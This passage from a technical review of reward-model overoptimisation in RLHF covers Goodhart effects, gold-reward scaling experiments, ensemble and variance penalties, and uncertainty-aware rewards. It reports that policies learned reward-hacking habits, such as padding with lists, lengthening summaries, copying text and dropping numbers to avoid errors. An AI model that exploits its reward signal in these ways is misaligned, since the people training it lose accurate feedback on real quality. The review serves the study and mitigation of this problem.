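| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
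| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 1.50 |

The proxy with rare errors is the better of the two with 100 samples. With 1,000, however, there is a 63% chance that it badly overrates at least one response, which is then selected almost regardless of its quality.

The true score recovers slightly at 10,000 because selection starts to favour the better responses among those that are overrated. This recovery depends on the error having a fixed maximum. A *heavy-tailed* error has no maximum, and the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true score of the selected responses returns to its starting value as the proxy threshold rises. This happens because an extremely high proxy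 score then nearly always comes from an ordinary response with an extreme error.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't rule this out. Developers measure drift by *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to each response and is expressed in units called nats. Suppose the starting model writes a certain worthless response once in a million times, and the proxy gives it a reward of 10,000. Raising its frequency to one in a thousand adds about 0.006 nats of drift and raises the average proxy reward by 10. If rewards were normally distributed with variance 1, the same drift could raise the average by at most about 0.11. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward has heavy tails, some policies always achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no drift.

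They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found distributions close to normal. They also searched for responses that one of the models, Starling 7B, would score unusually highly. Writing the best response from this search 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These models are old and the search was limited, but heavy tails are probably not the usual reason that gold rewards fall.

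Errors that depend on true quality are a more likely cause, and they can do damage even when they have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true scores are standard normal, responses with true scores between −1 and 1 have an error variance of 4, and the proxy is exact for the rest. Selecting responses with a proxy score above 1 gives an average true score of 0.74, but raising the threshold to 3 lowers it to 0.34. Under extreme selection the average should approach 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because noisy responses with higher true scores are more likely to pass a high threshold. With either limit, the average true score stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the error were light-tailed and independent of true quality.

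### The gold-reward experiments

Developers rarely have enough human judgements to trace a whole optimisation curve. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They optimised against each proxy using either best-of-$n$ sampling or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

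The gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

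Larger proxies and more labels both helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty acted like early stopping. It ended the drift sooner without giving a higher gold reward at the same distance.

Independent normal error can't produce a curve that falls. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy leaves the region where the proxy was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. The aggregator that gave length a weight of 0.2 in the earlier example would fail in the same way.

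Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated this design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how much drift a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, a policy that drifts by $K$ nats, using a reward learned from $M$ comparisons, can gain at most

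$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p = 0.001$, then 300,000 comparisons support about 6.4 nats of useful drift, and 3 million support about 8.7. Ten times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 17%. A curve of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in their experiments.

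### Penalising disagreement

If the proxy is unreliable in certain places, one remedy is to give less reward there. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the members of a reward ensemble. The first was the plain mean. The others were the lowest reward that any member gives, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

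$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{penalised}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

The lowest reward prevents overestimation as long as one member doesn't overrate the response.

Coste and colleagues followed the set-up of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with different seeds. They also ran a version in which they flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human annotators often disagree.

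For best-of-$n$ with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than a single model's without label noise and about 75% higher with it. The worst-case and penalised rewards led to no overoptimisation, while the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the worst-case and penalised rewards still led to some overoptimisation, but adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without visibly lowering performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

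With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold while a policy trained against their mean, but by only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. Without the penalty, the policy moved towards responses on which the members disagreed, and adding it mostly prevented this.

These results are good, but the experimental design suits ensembles. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, and random label flips don't favour any kind of response. Real preference labels can contain consistent mistakes, which every ensemble member would learn.

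#### How large should the penalty be?

Coste and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trial and found that a wide range of values worked. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives a value from theory. It imagines an adversary who can replace the believed distribution of the reward with a worse one but must pay for the change in KL divergence. If $\eta$ is the price per nat, the worst case is

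$$\tilde r = -\eta\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\eta}\big]$$

For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, this equals $\mu - s^2/2\eta$, which is the penalised reward with $\lambda = 1/2\eta$. A very large $\eta$ gives the plain mean, and a very small one gives the lowest member's reward. The paper suggests using the same $\eta$ as the policy's KL penalty, but presents this as a simplification because the two parameters serve different purposes.

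The normal formula can give too low a value when members' scores fall into separate groups. Suppose eight members score a response 2 and two score it −2. With $\eta = 0.25$, the exact formula gives −1.6, but the normal formula gives −3.9, far below any member's score.

It isn't obvious that uncertainty should lower a reward. A developer who wants the highest expected quality should care only about the mean, and *A Unifying Lens* shows that a Bayesian derivation of the same training objective adds $s^2/2\eta$ rather than subtracting it. The better argument for a penalty is that the mean is usually wrong for the responses a policy finds. In the example where half the scores are exact and half are noisy, dividing only the scores known to be noisy by three would make any further penalty unnecessary. Subtracting a variance is a crude substitute for that shrinkage. Some developers will also want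 a penalty because it protects against rare disasters.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels for two of their three tasks and reached less optimistic conclusions. They built ensembles of five from the T5 reward models described earlier, some whose members came from separate pretraining runs and some whose members shared one.

In best-of-$n$ sampling on Reddit summaries, 85.3% of the responses chosen by the average single reward model beat the starting policy's responses. The win rate was 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for the one with separate pretraining. The choice between mean, median and variance-penalised rewards made little difference. In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores sometimes fell as training continued, most often with single models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles.

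The main judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxy. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they instead used a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on those data. A judge trained on the same labels as the proxy can share its mistakes and therefore miss them.

They also tracked habits that the policies picked up against the separately pretrained ensembles:

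- For a helpful assistant, the share of answers containing a list rose to about 50%. It was about 8% in the preference data, among both preferred and rejected answers.
- For Reddit summaries, length doubled and so did the amount of text copied from the post. Annotators had only slightly favoured longer summaries.
- For summaries trained to be factual, the policy wrote shorter ones and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

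Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so disagreement between members did not reveal them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty reasonably well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same direction.

#### Why more members don't help

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that this has to happen. Under a KL penalty of $\eta$, the best possible policy for a reward $r$ multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\eta}$. As an ensemble grows, its mean reward approaches $\bar r$, the average over all the reward models that the training procedure could produce. The policy therefore approaches the best one for $\bar r$, which is ideal if $\bar r$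 equals the gold reward. But if all the members overrate a response by one point, so does $\bar r$, and adding members doesn't correct the error.

The strength of the KL penalty, $\eta$, determines how much a reward error distorts the policy. Overestimating a response's reward by one point multiplies its relative probability by $e^{1/\eta}$, compared with the policy optimised for the gold reward. This is a factor of 2.7 when $\eta = 1$ and about 150 when $\eta = 0.2$.

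The theory gives simple numbers when the rewards are jointly normal. At a KL divergence of $K$, the gold reward rises by $\sqrt{2K}$ times its standard deviation times its correlation with the proxy. Suppose the gold reward has variance 1, and each member's error consists of a shared part and an individual part, both independent of the gold reward and with variance 0.5. For $K = 2$:

| Members | Rise in proxy reward | Rise in gold reward |
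|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 1.58 |
| Unlimited | 2.45 | 1.63 |
| The gold reward itself | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Five members provide about three-quarters of an ensemble's maximum benefit, which fits Coste and colleagues' finding that adding a fifth member to an ensemble of four helped little. With unlimited members, the standard error of the ensemble's mean is zero, but the proxy still overstates the improvement by half.

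Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for an ensemble of $n$ members, but the constant can be as large as $e^{2m/\eta}/\eta$ for rewards no larger than $m$. With $m = 5$ and $\eta = 0.5$, that is about a billion, so the result offers no reassurance in practice. Their experiments, none of which used ensembles, show that best-of-$n$ comes close to the highest reward possible at each level of drift, while PPO and GRPO fall well short of it. Results for one kind of optimisation may therefore not hold for the other.

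### Newer uncertainty penalties

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to provide a useful penalty without a full ensemble. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURM, a model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward. It learns both from ordinary preference pairs by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over the two responses' reward distributions, much as PRISM's experts do.

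Sun and colleagues don't use the standard deviation as the penalty. They argue that a standard deviation of 10 is small if other responses' rewards are thousands of points away. They instead measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses. For two normal distributions the overlap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 s_1 s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right)$$

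The uncertainty $u$ is the average overlap with up to 10,000 recent responses, and the policy trains on $\mu - 10u$.

The PURM experiments used four public preference datasets, split in half. The proxy was trained on one half, and a separate reward model was trained on the other half to act as the judge. With a plain Bradley-Terry model as the proxy, the judge's score began to fall after about 1,500 training steps. An ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models delayed the fall slightly, and PURM delayed it to around step 3,000 and reached the highest peak. Without the penalty, PURM was only slightly better than the plain model, so the penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Multiplying $u$ by 100 instead of 10 prevented the policy from learning anything stable.

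However, the overlap is largest for a response whose reward is typical and close to zero for one whose reward is far from all the others. If every standard deviation is 1, a response with the same mean reward as the rest has an overlap of 1, while one with a mean 6 points higher has an overlap of 0.01. A response whose reward is greatly overestimated would therefore get almost no penalty. Comparing each response with recent ones from the same policy limits the problem, because the policy usually improves in small steps. The judge may also be too lenient, since it was trained on the same datasets as the proxy. Sun and colleagues don't report variation between training runs.

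A penalty based on distance avoids relying on disagreement between similar models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose features are unusual for the fine-tuned model that training starts from. If $h$ is a response's feature vector, measured from a reference point, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the starting model's features, the penalty is proportional to

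$$\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h}$$

The penalised reward is the worst case over all linear reward heads within a certain distance of the fitted one. The penalty can flag an unfamiliar response even if every reward model scores it highly, but it will also penalise a response that is unfamiliar because it is unusually good.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) shrinks the reward when ensemble members disagree or when human annotators do, so it covers both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Unlike subtracting a penalty, shrinking raises negative rewards. Halving a reward of −2 gives −1, so uncertainty improves a bad response's score. A developer who uses a discount should first shift the rewards so that the discount always lowers them.

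### Aggregators that share a first stage

For a two-stage model, the ensemble that needs the least compute is a pairs-only bootstrap. Its aggregators all use the same attribute scores, so they share every error in those scores.

Suppose people value correctness at 0.6 and politeness at 0.4. The correctness head overrates confident answers, which were rare in the data that trained it. Five aggregators give correctness weights of 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, with the remainder on politeness. They score two answers:

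| | Careful and correct | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness | 1 | −1 |
| Predicted correctness | 1 | 2 |
| Politeness, true and predicted | 1 | 1 |
| True reward | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Mean of the five rewards | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Lowest of the five rewards | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Mean minus variance, weights only | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Mean minus variance, weights and heads | 0.96 | 0.78 |

All five aggregators score the wrong answer higher, by nearly the same margin. Taking the lowest reward doesn't help, and neither does penalising the variance between aggregators, which is about 0.0002.

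The last row adds the uncertainty of the heads. The assumed standard deviation of the correctness score is 0.3 for the careful answer and 1.5 for the confident one, and that of the politeness score is 0.2 for both. Setting $\eta = 0.5$ makes the penalty equal to the variance. The confident answer then loses 0.82 and the careful one 0.04, which reverses their order.

In general, the reward can combine the worst-case formula with the delta-method variance from the section on understated uncertainty. Let $\Delta\hat a$ be the difference in attribute scores between a response and a fixed reference response to the same prompt. Then

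$$\tilde r = \hat w^\top\Delta\hat a - \frac{1}{2\eta}\Big[\underbrace{\Delta\hat a^\top \mathrm{Var}(\hat w)\,\Delta\hat a}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{\hat w^\top J V_1 J^\top \hat w}_{\text{attribute heads}} + \underbrace{2\,\Delta\hat a^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\hat w,\hat\theta)\,J^\top\hat w}_{\text{covariance}} + \underbrace{\hat w^\top T\,\hat w}_{\text{leftover error}}\Big]$$

$T$, estimated from a validation sample, is the covariance of the errors that would remain in the attribute differences even with unlimited ratings. An ensemble of aggregators on frozen heads estimates only the first term in the brackets. *A Unifying Lens* considers single-stage rewards and has no experiments, so only algebra supports this extension.

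The saved refits from a joint bootstrap give the first three terms without derivatives. With linear heads and a linear aggregator, each refit reduces to a vector of 4,096 numbers, so computing the variance takes almost no time compared with running the language model.

The term for the attribute heads is a kind of distance penalty. For a least-squares head, the variance of a score is the variance of the rating noise times $h^\top\big(\sum_j h_jh_j^\top\big)^{-1}h$, where $j$ runs over the rated responses. This has the same form as the distance in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, but it measures how far a response is from the ones that people rated, which seem a better reference point for an attribute score.

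#### How the penalty changes training

A small calculation shows what happens when a policy trains against this reward. Suppose that correctness has a weight of 1, and that confident tone varies with variance 1 among the starting model's responses and has no value to anyone. By mistake, the correctness head adds $\varepsilon$ points for each unit of confident tone. The developer doesn't know $\varepsilon$ but estimates correctly that such errors have a standard deviation of $s$. The best policy then shifts the average tone by

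$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}\ \text{ without the variance penalty,} \qquad \frac{\varepsilon}{\eta + s^2/\eta}\ \text{ with it}$$

If $\varepsilon$, $s$ and $\eta$ are all 0.5, the variance penalty reduces the shift from 1.0 to 0.5. If the developer relaxes the KL penalty to $\eta = 0.25$, the shift without the variance penalty doubles to 2.0, while the shift with it falls to 0.4. The variance penalty matters most when optimisation is strong. But the estimate of $s$ is zero if it comes from aggregators with the same frozen heads, and the variance penalty then has no effect at any setting.

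Resampling can't detect a consistent mistake in the ratings. Only trusted ratings can reveal one, and they must cover responses like those the policy writes after some training. If they show a consistent error, the developer should subtract it from the score instead of treating it as variance.

#### Fresh feedback

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model to them. Gao and colleagues estimate from their curve for reinforcement learning that splitting the optimisation into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold reward. This estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round sum to $d$.

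For a staged model, refitting only the aggregator would probably capture little of this gain. New comparisons would show that confident, wrong answers lose, but with the heads frozen, the aggregator can only lower the weight on correctness, which also takes reward away from careful answers that are correct. The heads also need new ratings. The same limit applies to the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, in which more comparisons support more drift, because it assumes a reward model that can learn about individual responses, which is impossible with only a handful of aggregator weights.

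### Tests on composite rewards

The experiments on ensembles, label noise and pretraining seeds all used rewards with a single output, so applying them to staged models is an inference. Ahmed and colleagues ran the closest test of a low-compute ensemble and found that heads on a shared backbone did as well as separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a different comparison, in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than linear heads. Neither result gives much support for using several aggregators on one frozen set of scores, because Ahmed and colleagues trained their backbone along with the heads, and even linear heads on thousands of frozen features can differ from one another far more than aggregators with 19 inputs.

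Some experiments in earlier sections trained policies against rewards with several parts. The quality-and-length reward that Zhang and colleagues tested still allowed overoptimization. URW, RaRE and PRISM produced better policies than their simpler alternatives, which suggests that information about first-stage reliability is useful in training. But of those three, only PRISM fits its second stage to preferences, and none carries uncertainty from both stages into the reward.

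Another approach limits each part of the reward directly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method by Moskovitz and colleagues (2023), who tested it on several rule-based rewards at once. The developer first trains policies without a KL penalty and notes the proxy score at which the gold score peaks. The developer then trains again, aiming for that score without exceeding it and staying as close as possible to the starting model. With a two-stage reward, each attribute could have its own limit, so if correctness scores above 1.5 stopped tracking trusted ratings, the policy would earn nothing for exceeding 1.5. This requires trusted ratings of optimised responses but no variance estimate. The limits can also depend on each other, because a policy that can no longer gain from correctness will optimise politeness harder, perhaps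 past the point where that score was reliable.
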